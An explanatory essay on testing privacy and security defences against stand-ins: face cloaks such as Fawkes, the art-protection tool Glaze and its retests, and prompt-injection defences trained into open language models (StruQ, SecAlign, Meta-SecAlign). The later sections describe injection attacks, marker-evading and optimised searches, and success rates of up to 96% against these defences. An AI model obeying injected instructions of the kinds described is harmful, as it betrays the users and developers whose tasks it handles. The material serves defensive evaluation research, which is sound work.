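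The two one-user figures come from *FaceCure*, the code that accompanies the paper. They agree with the paper's averages, in which LowKey works against MagFace but Fawkes 1.0 does not. Fawkes 0.3 substantially raised the error rate of only the extractor it was built on. The photos and the matching rule were the same throughout, so the fall from 100% to 0% for Fawkes 1.0 came from the change of model.

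Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that a tracker can wait for better recognisers. Their face experiments support this less directly than the ordering by date suggests. Fawkes 1.0 failed against MagFace, but MagFace had come out a month earlier, so the failure shows poor transfer to a recogniser that already existed. Fawkes 0.3 failed against older extractors as well as newer ones.

The CLIP result is better evidence about the future, but it depended on how the model was adapted. Ordinary training on faces gave more than 95% accuracy but removed most of CLIP's resistance to cloaks. Averaging the weights of the original and retrained models, with 60% from the retrained one, restored the resistance. The averaged model had 92% accuracy, and LowKey protected only 16% of photos against it. A tracker who trained CLIP only for accuracy would have had a newer recogniser without most of that resistance.

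In a separate experiment on ordinary photographs, which tests the effect of time more cleanly, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built adversarial images using four classifiers from around 2015 and tried them on later ones. Accuracy fell from 76% to 8% on a classifier from December 2015, but only from 83% to 57% on one from October 2020. The trend was uneven, since one 2019 model's accuracy still fell from 82% to 26%. Old perturbations seem to weaken as models improve, but some of their effect can last for years.

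### Trackers who train on cloaks

A tracker can also adapt deliberately, because anyone can download the cloaking tools. In August 2020 the head of the face-recognition company Clearview AI suggested using Fawkes to improve its model. Ben Zhao, one of Fawkes's makers, replied in the University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* that such training "does not work against a poisoning attack", because the company wouldn't know which of a user's photos were cloaked.

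Radiya-Dixit and colleagues got around this problem by making cloaked photos themselves. They ran the tools on photos of 265 people and trained the WebFace extractor on the original and cloaked versions under the same names. They then tested it on cloaked users outside this group. The recogniser made no more errors on these users than on the average person, so it did not need to know which of their photos were cloaked. This part of the fall in protection is an attack gap, because the tracker began with the same extractor and attacked the cloak harder.

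They also trained a detector that found cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and recall. A tracker could use it to discard those photos and keep any unaltered ones, or to single out people who were trying to hide.

A recogniser can resist cloaks without becoming less accurate on other photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran MagFace first and used a more resistant model only when MagFace's confidence was low, which happened for fewer than 2% of unaltered photos. The combined system resisted the cloaks and was at least as accurate as MagFace alone on unaltered photos.

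These tests helped the tracker in some ways, such as by using carefully selected photos and a single cloaked user, but helped the user in others. Every online photo was cloaked, and all faces were already aligned, so the cloaks didn't have to work after an unknown cropping process. The tracker's first guess also had to be right, whereas the police might accept a list of 50 names.

### A published photo keeps its old cloak

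Once a tracker has copied a photo, the user can't improve the photo's cloak, but the tracker can still run newer recognisers on it. The photo's long-term safety therefore depends on its protection rate against the best recogniser anyone ever uses on it. If that rate is 95% in 2021 but 10% against a recogniser from 2024, the photo's long-term protection is at most 10%. Testers face a similar problem when a provider silently updates a language model, but in that case the owner can usually update the defence too.

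Something like this happened with Azure. In *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, an MIT Technology Review article from May 2021, Emily Wenger, another of Fawkes's makers, said that Azure had suddenly begun to resist some of the team's cloaked images and that she did not know why. The team released an update that worked against Azure again, and Wenger called the situation a "cat-and-mouse arms race".

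Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that there can be no arms race, because updating a cloak protects only future photos. A tracker who has found a way to train on the old ones can ignore everything posted since. Faces change slowly enough for this to work, so a recogniser trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. Fawkes 1.0 alone gave complete protection against Celeb1M, but almost none to users who had cloaked half their photos with the older version (the mixed-version result in the table).

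The user also cannot tell whether the cloak worked, because the tracker's recogniser is private and nobody tells people when a search has found them. BGR suggests showing a chatbot the original and the cloaked photo and asking whether they show the same person. This is another test on a stand-in, and a poor one, because the chatbot's answer is weak evidence of how an unknown extractor would place the photo among millions of others. According to BGR, people could still download Fawkes in early 2026, although its makers had last updated it in May 2022, by which time it had more than 840,000 downloads.

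### Can any cloak succeed?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues claim that no tool of this kind can protect users' privacy. Their experiments cover only three cloaks, so the general claim rests on the argument that trackers act after users do. This argument assumes that trackers keep old photos and that some later recogniser will resist the cloak. Both are plausible, but the second is a prediction. They also mention that a cloak with secret random choices for each user might hinder deliberate adaptation, because training on one person's cloaks would not help with another's. Nobody had built such a cloak, and it would still be vulnerable to better recognisers.

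Shan and colleagues, who made Fawkes, conceded part of this from the start. They wrote that they were "under no illusion" that the system was future-proof, and they hoped to make unauthorised recognition harder and more expensive. A cloak that works for two years achieves this for that long, especially against a tracker who never updates the recogniser. The argument against cloaks therefore seems right about lasting protection but too strong if it means that they are useless. Temporary protection can still do harm if it persuades people to post photos they would otherwise have kept private, a danger that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also raise.

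Old photos without cloaks also weaken protection. Zhao argued in 2020 that a user's cloaked photos would eventually outnumber the old ones. But in the Fawkes paper's own test, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a user's photos had no cloak. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unaltered photo could greatly reduce protection. A tracker could also use only photos from before 2020, when no one had a cloak, and such photos probably exist for most adults.

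### Newer cloaks and more realistic tests

Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues propose FaceCloak, which learns a personal mask that a user can add to any photo. They compare it with 29 other methods on ten recognition models. Testing on more models makes it less likely that the results hold for only one of them, but ten current models can't represent future ones.

In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined how researchers had tested 13 methods published since 2021, not including Fawkes or LowKey. Real systems find the face, align it and crop it. None of the test code they could read for methods published after 2021 aligned the face. Most of it shrank the whole photo to fit the recogniser, or at best cropped it roughly around the face. These tests could therefore give wrong results even with the right extractor, because the image was not prepared as it would be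 in a real system.

A simple cloak made with a standard gradient attack protected 54.8% of photos against four older recognisers when the test used the whole photo, but only 24.4% after proper alignment. Against three modern recognisers not used to build the cloak, protection fell from 40.9% to 1.9%. It fell mainly because rescaling the face disrupted the cloak's fine pattern, while cropping mattered much less. Skipping alignment can also make a cloak look weaker. TIP-IM, a 2021 method built and tested on aligned faces, scored 42.9% with alignment and 17.8% without it.

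Parlayıcı and colleagues then compared both kinds of laboratory test with commercial services. The aligned test, the more realistic stand-in, was much more accurate than the whole-photo test on both services, but still far off on Amazon Rekognition. For the simple cloak, the whole-photo test gave 72.0% protection and the aligned test 13.0%, while actual protection on Face++ was 13.1%. Over four kinds of cloak, the aligned test's average error was 7.2 points on Face++ and 23.8 on Rekognition, compared with 31.7 and 48.2 for the whole-photo test.

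Including alignment in the search for the cloak, as LowKey had done in 2021, raised protection by 24 to 58 points on the modern recognisers and Face++. Cloaks can therefore still work against current systems. This is consistent with the view of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who expected that someone could build a cloak to beat CLIP but that it would fail against a later model.

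## Glaze: retesting an art-protection tool whose code is closed

In September 2022, professional artists asked the University of Chicago group behind Fawkes for help. People were using image generators to copy individual artists' styles, and the artists wanted a way to keep showing their work online. The group built Glaze, a free program that slightly alters a picture before the artist posts it, and released it in March 2023. By June, artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times. The group keeps the code closed, so outsiders can run Glaze on pictures of their choice but can't read the code or change how it works.

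### Copying a style, and cloaking it

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion turns a written prompt into a picture. It can often imitate a famous painter because its training data included many of that painter's works. Someone who wants to imitate a lesser-known artist can *fine-tune* the generator, which means continuing its training on a small set of the artist's pictures, with the artist's name in each caption. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card are enough.

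Face cloaks work poorly on art. When the group adapted Fawkes to pictures, artists judged the protection successful in only 41% of their ratings. A face recogniser's features mainly describe identity, but a generator's features must describe everything needed to redraw the picture. A cloak that shifts all of them at once wastes most of its effect on objects and layout.

Glaze therefore starts by making a second version of the picture with the same content in another style, for example a portrait redone as a Van Gogh. It then searches for a small change δ to the original picture x that minimises

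‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0).

Here T is the other style, Ω(x, T) is the restyled picture, and Φ is a feature extractor of the kind that generators use. Since the original and restyled pictures differ mainly in style, the search mainly changes style features. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to people, and p is the permitted difference, normally 0.05. The search can exceed this limit, but doing so adds a penalty. If δ reaches an LPIPS of 0.07, the penalty is 0.02α, which is worthwhile whenever the change reduces the first term by more.

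A generator fine-tuned on cloaked pictures should then learn a mixture of the artist's style and the other one. Shan and colleagues argue that even a weakened cloak can be useful here, because any shift in the style a generator learns shows up in its pictures, whereas a face recogniser either identifies the right person or doesn't.

### How the makers tested it

Glaze's makers couldn't know which image generator an imitator would use. Their main stand-in was Stable Diffusion 2.1, the newest version of the model family that most imitators used. They also tried DALL·E-mega, an open model with a different design, and scenario.gg, a commercial service that imitates a style from uploaded pictures by an undisclosed method.

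Artists judged the results in two surveys. The first had 1,156 participants, 151 of whom also took the second, longer survey. Participants saw four imitations beside four originals and rated Glaze's success on a five-point scale. The protection rate is the share who chose "successful" or "very successful". The table gives the rates for four living artists, who had supplied private work that the generators had not seen.

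| Imitator's generator | Protection rate without Glaze | With Glaze |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| DALL·E-mega | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| scenario.gg | 6.2% | 92.5% |

Glaze scored best against DALL·E-mega, but almost a third of the ratings counted as protection even without a cloak, because the model was bad at imitating any artist. Testing with a weak stand-in for the imitator can therefore overstate how well a defence works.

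Glaze's makers also tested countermeasures, assuming that the imitator knew the algorithm and had the same feature extractor. Adding noise to the cloaked pictures or compressing them left the protection rate above 87%, and cleaning up the resulting imitations left it above 85%. When they retrained the generator on cloaked art, following the method that had beaten Fawkes and LowKey, the rate stayed above 88%. Some of this protection came from the countermeasures damaging the imitations, since artists also counted an ugly imitation as a success for Glaze.

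### The retest

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2025; first published in June 2024) compared Glaze with two open-source tools, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist. Anti-DreamBooth was designed to protect photos of people from a fine-tuning method called DreamBooth. It alters a picture so that the generator's training error on it stays high. Mist combines that approach with a Glaze-like distortion of the picture's features.

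The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a public script, using 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They did this with each tool's protected pictures, first unaltered and then cleaned in four ways. They then generated images from ten prompts per artist.

Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared pairs of imitations, one from a generator trained on protected art and the other from one trained on the unprotected originals. They chose the better-looking image and, in a separate study, the one closer to the artist's style. The success rate is the share of answers that favoured the imitation made from protected art. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked very well.

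With *noisy upscaling*, the most effective cleaning method, the median success rate across artists was above 40% for Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. That is close to having no protection. If judges always prefer the image from unprotected art when they notice a difference and guess when they don't, a 40% rate means they noticed no difference in 80% of the pairs.

This 40% is not directly comparable with the makers' 94%. If Glaze had no effect, the makers' measure would give about 5% and the retesters' measure 50%. The makers also used artists as judges, while the retesters used crowd workers. Several of the artists said they could tell imitations from originals on close inspection but doubted that the public would. If the main harm is lost commissions, crowd workers may better represent the people whose opinion matters.

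Most of the disagreement between the two studies looks like an attack gap. Both used Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the generator doesn't explain it. Hönig and colleagues ran the real Glaze program, version 1.1, so a faulty re-implementation doesn't explain it either. They also had the same kind of judges rate imitations with and without cleaning, so the improvement from cleaning can't be due to a change of judges.

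### Why a small change in procedure mattered

Glaze protected images less well than Hönig and colleagues expected, even before they cleaned any of them. They had used a public fine-tuning script, and after Glaze's makers shared their own, they traced the discrepancy to minor differences between the two. They illustrated this with sample images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older version, so the size of the effect in their main study is uncertain. But the public script wasn't designed to defeat Glaze, and artists can't control which script an imitator uses.

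A cloak has to be faint, so it consists largely of fine detail that a person barely notices. It works only if the generator learns that detail as part of the style during fine-tuning. How much it learns depends on the training settings, and the makers had tested mainly one combination. Cleaning goes further than changing the settings because it alters the image itself. Noisy upscaling, which works on similar principles to the purifier DiffPure, uses a generative model trained on ordinary pictures, so it tends to replace the cloak's fine detail with ordinary texture.

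Glaze's makers had run a similar test. They used denoising and upscaling tools on the finished imitations, after the generator had already learned from the cloaked artworks. Repairing the artworks before training gives the generator better material to learn from. Both procedures use the same kinds of tool, so a list of countermeasures that names only the tools would make them look equivalent.

### What a ranking of the three tools would mean

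A stronger cloak generally protects better but is easier to see, so a fair comparison needs a common limit on visible change. Hönig and colleagues set Mist and Anti-DreamBooth to a maximum change of 8/255, or 8 steps per colour value. Glaze uses the soft LPIPS penalty instead of a fixed limit, and its public program offers only three strength settings. Glaze's makers declined to share code with adjustable settings, so Hönig and colleagues used the public program at its highest setting.

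The two kinds of limit permit different changes. Under the pixel limit, a tool can shift every point of a clear blue sky by 8, which people may notice, but cannot shift even one point in a patch of rough brushwork by 9. Under a perceptual limit, a tool could barely change the sky and shift the brushwork by 20 or 30. No single LPIPS value corresponds to 8/255, because the same pixel change is more visible in some pictures than in others.

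If Glaze came out slightly ahead of Mist, its method might be better, or its highest setting might have altered the pictures more. If it came out slightly behind, it might have altered them less. A small difference between the tools is therefore weak evidence of which algorithm is better. It may still help an artist choose between the programs at those settings, provided the artist would be willing to post either result.

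The makers' own figures show why this last condition matters. At p = 0.05, the protection rate was 93.3%, and more than 92% of artists were willing to post the cloaked picture. At p = 0.2, the protection rate rose to 96.1%, but only about a third were willing. A proper comparison would run each tool at many strengths and plot its protection against the visible change. Under a strong attack, the curves might differ considerably from those in the makers' tests.

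A tester without Glaze's code could still make the comparison somewhat fairer by adjusting the other tools. They could measure the average LPIPS between a set of pictures and the versions altered by the public Glaze program, then adjust Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, whose code is open, to match it. This would still favour Glaze somewhat, because its search takes LPIPS into account and the others' searches don't. Matching the tools on the largest pixel change would instead favour Mist and Anti-DreamBooth.

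The finding that all three tools failed doesn't depend on a common limit. The retesters used the strongest setting available to artists in version 1.1. A version of Glaze with a much stronger cloak might have withstood the tests, but none was available to download.

### The makers' reply

The team, now called the Glaze Project, thanked the retesters for sharing the results before publication and confirmed that noisy upscaling removed much of version 1's protection. It also found "some impact" on version 2.0, which Hönig and colleagues had checked only on a few examples, without a full human study. Its main technical objection was that cleaning removes the artist's own detail along with the cloak. Faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures lose the most detail, while smooth, flat-coloured styles are easier to clean.

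This limits what the median shows, because a painter of heavy textures may be better protected than the typical artist in the study. The result still stands, since the judges compared style as well as image quality and the median was close to 50%.

For its reply, the project first tested noisy upscaling with a version it had built itself. Once Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the project added new results and acknowledged that the original attack produced better images. Testing with an attack rebuilt from its description can therefore overstate a defence's strength, and testing a rebuilt defence can understate it.

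An earlier dispute concerned the choice of artists used to test IMPRESS, another method for removing cloaks, published in 2023. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, ran the original code and found that it had little effect for artists who weren't already famous historical figures in the generator's training data. They also objected to its measures of success and found that IMPRESS spoiled imitations made from unprotected pictures. Monet is a bad stand-in for a living illustrator because a generator can paint like Monet whether or not the cleaning worked. Using historical artists therefore makes the test harder for the defence and easier for the attack. Half of the artists in the later retest were contemporary, which answers much of this objection.

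The deeper disagreement is whether to offer imperfect protection at all. The Glaze Project interprets the retest as an argument that a breakable tool is worse than none. It compares Glaze to spam filters and antivirus programs, which are useful although attackers sometimes beat them, and says artists can apply updated cloaks to their pictures. An updated cloak doesn't protect copies an imitator has already saved, and the same is true of face photos. But an artist's style can change more than a face does. Over 81% of the surveyed artists said their style had changed during their career, and half of those were less worried about theft of the old style. The spam-filter analogy is weaker where false confidence leads people to post what they would otherwise have kept private, as with face cloaks.

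### Should the code stay closed?

The project says that Glaze is "not open source, so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". This aim is reasonable if many imitators are hobbyists who follow published instructions, and if a few years of protection are valuable while courts and legislators catch up. The makers have said from the start that Glaze is not a permanent solution.

Researchers could still retest Glaze without its code, because noisy upscaling doesn't require knowing how Glaze computes its cloak. As with Fawkes, anyone can also use the program to make pairs of original and cloaked pictures. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used pairs like these to train a system that recognises, reconstructs and removes a protective pattern. According to the University of Cambridge, it detected pictures protected by Nightshade, a related tool from the Glaze team, with 99.98%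 accuracy.

The secrecy is also in tension with the original paper, which assumed an imitator with full knowledge of the algorithm and still reported protection rates above 85%. If Glaze were that robust against informed imitators, publishing the code would do little harm, and if it weren't, outside researchers would have good reason to examine it. The makers could answer that they had tried only the attacks they could think of, and that secrecy adds protection in case someone finds a better one. Still, secrecy most clearly hindered the comparison with other tools, because that comparison needed adjustable settings.

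The Glaze team could let others test the tool without making its code public. It could share the code on request, for research only, as the LightShed researchers do with theirs. Or it could cloak a tester's pictures at agreed strengths and return them, without sharing any code.

### Later versions and tests

The Glaze Project responded to noisy upscaling with version 2.1 in June 2024. It published sample images that suggested better resistance, but these are much weaker evidence than a human study. The project also noted that results varied a lot between artists and that styles the generator had already learned, such as anime, were more exposed. The current version in September 2026 was 2.2, which the project describes on its home page as adding support for new graphics cards, not as a stronger cloak.

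*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) ran LightShed's detector on pictures from the real tools. It flagged 93.8% of the Nightshade pictures but 50.0% of the Glaze ones, which the paper attributes to Glaze's fainter, style-based changes. The low detection rate for Glaze would hinder a company trying to find cloaked pictures among millions. It offers less protection against an imitator who has already picked an artist, because the imitator can clean every picture without checking which are cloaked.

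Newer attacks rely even less on knowledge of a particular tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) uses general image-editing models to clean protected pictures. It compares them, on pictures protected with Mist, with INSIGHT, a specialised attack guided by a photograph of the protected picture. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) studies a related kind of protection, against unauthorised editing, and assumes an attacker who has only the protected picture but may process it in any way, including cleaning it, before using it. Testing Glaze 2.2 against such an attacker would need cleaning methods newer than the one version 2.1 was built to resist.

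## Prompt-injection defences trained into open models

Glaze's code was closed, but outsiders could still run the program. They have less access when a defence against prompt injection consists of changes to a language model's weights, because they can make those changes only to an open model.

An application built on a language model usually sends the model an instruction from the developer or user, such as a request to rate a job applicant, joined to the data it applies to, such as the applicant's CV. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts another instruction in the data. The attack succeeds if the model follows the injected instruction, even if it also completes the original task. The usual threat model assumes that the attacker knows the original instruction and can write anything in the data, but cannot change the original instruction.

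*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to an old fault in telephone networks. Early payphones sent control signals down the same line as the caller's voice, so people could get free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into the handset. Engineers fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. A language model likewise receives instructions and data through one channel, and ordinary training teaches it to follow instructions wherever they appear.

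Separating instructions from data requires changing the model itself. StruQ adds new tokens (the units of text a model reads) to the vocabulary, then trains a *base model*, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. Nobody can do either through a chatbot's public interface, so Chen and colleagues urge commercial providers to let others fine-tune their base models.

### StruQ: reserved markers and supervised training

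StruQ combines a program that prepares the input with a model trained to read it. The program puts reserved markers before the instruction, the data and the place where the answer should begin. A filter deletes any copies of the markers from the data, so an attacker can't fake the start of a new instruction. The filter runs until nothing changes, because deleting one marker can create another. For example, if the marker were XY, deleting it once from XXYY would leave XY.

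Chen and colleagues trained on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added another example's instruction to the end of the data. In the last quarter, the added text was a fake answer to the real instruction followed by a new instruction, so that the first task seemed finished. Examples without any data stayed as they were. The correct output, y_w, was always the answer to the real instruction. Training minimised −log p(y_w | x), where x is the input, including any injection.

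The StruQ paper tested its defence on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, using 208 tasks. The best hand-written attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96% on both undefended models, and StruQ cut this to 2% or less. Attacks that search for a good injection succeeded more often against the defended models. TAP, in which a language model rewrites the injection about 100 times, had an ASR of 9% on Llama and 36% on Mistral. GCG, which uses the model's gradients to choose a string of tokens to add, had an ASR of 58% on Llama and 56% on Mistral, but it requires white-box access and up to 256,000 queries per task.

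Chen and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that used markers slightly different from the real ones. Most of these markers got past the filter, but they rarely worked on the trained model. An attack designed for a particular defence isn't necessarily strong. The adaptive attack's ASR was at most 1%, far below that of GCG, which wasn't designed for StruQ.

### SecAlign: training on a good and a bad answer

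*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024), a successor to StruQ also led by Chen, argues that StruQ teaches the model which answer to give but not which to avoid. In a ten-class classifier, raising the probability of one class lowers the others. A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens has V^L possible answers of length L, so making one answer more likely has little effect on any other particular answer, including the one the attacker wants.

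Each SecAlign training example therefore has three parts: an input x that contains an injection, the wanted answer y_w, and an unwanted answer y_l that obeys the injection. Nobody has to write the unwanted answers. The injected instruction comes from another example in the collection, which already includes an answer to it. Training then uses *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which minimises

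−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training leaves the wanted answer's log-probability unchanged and lowers the unwanted answer's by 30. The expression inside σ is then 0.1 × 30 = 3, and the loss falls to about 0.05.

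In an experiment on Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the unwanted answers to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the strongest optimised attack succeeded in 97% of cases without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. Hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign on any of the five open models tested, which all had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

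Chen and colleagues also wanted to compare SecAlign with Instruction Hierarchy, an OpenAI method that trains a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above anything in the data. OpenAI had published no implementation, so the researchers could not add the method to their open models. Instead, they tested GPT-4o-mini, which reportedly used it, and measured an attack success rate of 1% for one hand-written attack. They could not run the optimised attacks, which had been the most effective against StruQ. They acknowledge that the comparison is far from equal because the underlying models differ.

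### More than one injected instruction

A real attacker can ask a model to do anything, but Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that the attack success rates for StruQ and SecAlign were measured mainly with a single injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed word.

They also object to how the earlier papers measured *utility*, the quality of a model's work when nobody is attacking it. In those papers, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the defended and undefended models won about equally often. That doesn't show that the defence did no harm, because two models can beat a weaker one equally often and still differ greatly in quality.

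Jia and colleagues tested the StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defences' inventors had released, so neither the model nor the defence was a substitute. They compared both directly with the undefended model on a wide range of real and injected tasks. One benchmark had seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, and the other had multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Because some tasks have no simple right answer, they report the average score on the injected task, from 0 to 1, instead of an attack success rate.

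| Measure | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged better than the undefended model's | n/a | 21.6% | 36.4% |
| Utility, language tasks | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Utility, MMLU | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GCG attack, language tasks | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Adapted GCG attack, language tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| GCG attack, MMLU | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Adapted GCG attack, MMLU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

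The adapted attack gets around the filter by using the ordinary tokens whose internal representations are closest to those of the reserved markers. Chen and colleagues had tried a similar idea against StruQ by hand and failed, but Jia and colleagues combined it with GCG's search.

GCG is slow, so its scores come from only 50 language cases and 25 MMLU cases, but the rise from 8% to 72% is too large to be chance. The tasks changed along with the attack, so the difference between the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the attack. However, the threat model always allowed the attacker to choose the instruction, and none of the difference comes from using a substitute model.

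The evidence from hand-written attacks is weaker. The best of these scored between 0.03 and 0.14 against the two defences, which Jia and colleagues interpret as partial success. In the MMLU test, however, both the real and the injected task are multiple-choice questions, so a model that ignores the injection and gets the real question wrong will sometimes choose the attacker's option by chance. With four options and an accuracy of 35%, this could happen in about 20% of cases, which is higher than the scores of 0.10 and 0.14 recorded in that test.

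GPT-4o-mini did much worse than in the SecAlign paper, which reported an attack success rate of 1%. A hand-written attack scored 0.68 on the language tasks and 0.75 on MMLU. The two tests used different attacks and different injected tasks. The earlier figure also depended on presenting the data as tool output, which Instruction Hierarchy ranks lowest, so a test that presents the data differently may not trigger the defence. Without an undefended copy of GPT-4o-mini, outsiders can't tell how much the training helped in either test.

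### Meta-SecAlign and the case for an open defended model

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the method to much larger models, mainly Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They argue that academics had mostly tested defences on models of about 8 billion parameters, while companies kept stronger defended models behind closed interfaces, so outsiders had no defended model that was both open to inspection and capable of serious work as an agent. They released the weights of an 8B and a 70B version under licences that allow commercial use. A business that adopts one of these models doesn't need a stand-in, because anyone can test the same weights.

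Scaling up revealed that the original SecAlign could make an agent ignore its user's request. The team tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as reading files and sending messages. AgentDojo pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to produce 949 test cases. With SecAlign, the 70B model's ASR fell from 14.7% to 0%, but its utility fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. In training, the injection had always come at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction it received. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, which follows the developer's general rules. The model gave no response to such requests, which also kept it from carrying out attackers' tasks.

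Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It puts about half of the training injections at the start of the data, and it takes both the wanted and the unwanted answers from the undefended model instead of from an older one. On AgentDojo, the 70B version had a utility of 84.5% and an attack success rate of 1.9%. The undefended model's utility was 59.8%, and it is odd for a defence to raise utility. According to the team's logs, the undefended model often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in a loop, and the training happened to remove both faults. The team doesn't know why, and the other models it tested showed no such gain.

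Chen and colleagues also ran GCG on both sizes, using the old test of getting the model to print a fixed word. The attack succeeded 20.7% of the time on the 8B version and 47.1% on the 70B version. Using the small model as a stand-in would therefore have underestimated the large model's attack success rate by about 26 points. This is a rare direct measurement of the gap between two models, although their training settings also differed slightly, and a stronger attack might change the difference.

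### From 2% to 96%

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including Meta-SecAlign, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. They quote an attack success rate of 2% for Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo. Their search attack, which they also used against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, raised it to 96%. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated eight new injections and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries per case.

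The two teams almost certainly tested the same weights. Nasr and colleagues describe their model as a 70B version of Llama 3.3 with the Meta-SecAlign training, which matches the released model, and they mention no retraining of their own. They don't identify the exact file, so they may have used an earlier release than the one behind the latest published figures. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues say their model remains vulnerable to this search attack, among others.

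However, Nasr and colleagues used different cases, taking 80 from three of AgentDojo's settings and leaving out banking, which they considered less realistic. Their own static test is therefore a better baseline than the published 2%. On these 80 cases, the ASR rose from 5% under the static attack to 96% under the search. With Prompt Sandwiching added, as in Chen and colleagues' own AgentDojo tests, it rose from 4% to 99%. The model, defence and cases stayed the same within each comparison, so the attack gap accounts for the whole rise, which was 91 points without Prompt Sandwiching and 95 with it.

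The undefended Llama model had an ASR of 35% under the static attack and 100% under the search. The training prevented most attacks in the static test but only about three in 80 in the search. It also raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37, which is still very few.

StruQ did no better. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it when the target became more likely to print the chosen word. The attacking model succeeded in every case they tested. Some of its attacks earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which revealed little about the defence. Automated scores can therefore overstate an attack as well as a defence, and the researchers checked their successful attacks by hand.

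These results don't show how well the same training would work in a closed commercial model. Only OpenAI could train Meta-SecAlign into GPT-5 Mini, for example, so the model gap remains unknown. If the defence stops only 4% of attacks on the open model, it can do at most 4 percentage points worse on the closed one, but it could do much better. Even without an added defence, GPT-5 Mini withstood the search in 25% of cases.

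### Weak models can look safe

A static test can also overstate a defence's strength because the stand-in is too weak to carry out the attack. An attack succeeds on AgentDojo only if the agent finds the text that contains the injection, understands the attacker's task and makes the right tool calls. An agent that fails at any of these steps counts as robust. The Meta-SecAlign team's results for undefended models show this pattern.

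| Undefended model | Utility on AgentDojo | ASR on AgentDojo | ASR when the task is to print a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% | 3.4% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 56.7% | 4.9% | 87.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% | 14.7% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% | 26.7% | 100% |

The last column suggests that Qwen3-4B isn't especially good at recognising injections. When the attacker's task was easy enough, it followed the injection every time, as did the larger model in its family. Yet 96.6% of AgentDojo attacks fail against Qwen3-4B even without a working defence, so a researcher could truthfully report that failure rate for a defence that does nothing.

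Meta-SecAlign lowered the attack success rate from 3.4% to 0.7% on Qwen3-4B and from 26.7% to 2.2% on Qwen3.6-27B. It removed about 79% of successful attacks on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. Someone who compared only the final rates would conclude that the defence works better on small models.

Capability may not explain the whole difference. Dividing each model's ASR by its utility to correct for capability gives about 8% for Qwen3-4B and 30% for Qwen3.6-27B, which shrinks the gap from nearly eightfold to nearly fourfold. This correction is crude because the attacker's tasks may be harder or easier than the user's. A better one would give the model each of the attacker's tasks as an ordinary user request and measure ASR only on those it can complete. The two Qwen models also come from different generations, so they probably differ in more than capability.

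Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three undefended Llama models, and the most capable had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark they compared. They would have preferred to train models of several sizes on identical data but couldn't afford to, so they assumed Meta had trained the three Llama models in similar ways.

More capable models aren't necessarily more vulnerable. On AgentDojo, GPT-5 had a utility of 80.4% and an attack success rate of 0.2%, while Gemini 3 Pro had 92.8% and 2.3%. Both companies have added defences, so these results don't contradict the pattern among undefended models. A weak open stand-in may therefore be safer than a commercial assistant because it can't complete the attacker's task, or less safe because it lacks the company's defences.

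### What the training teaches

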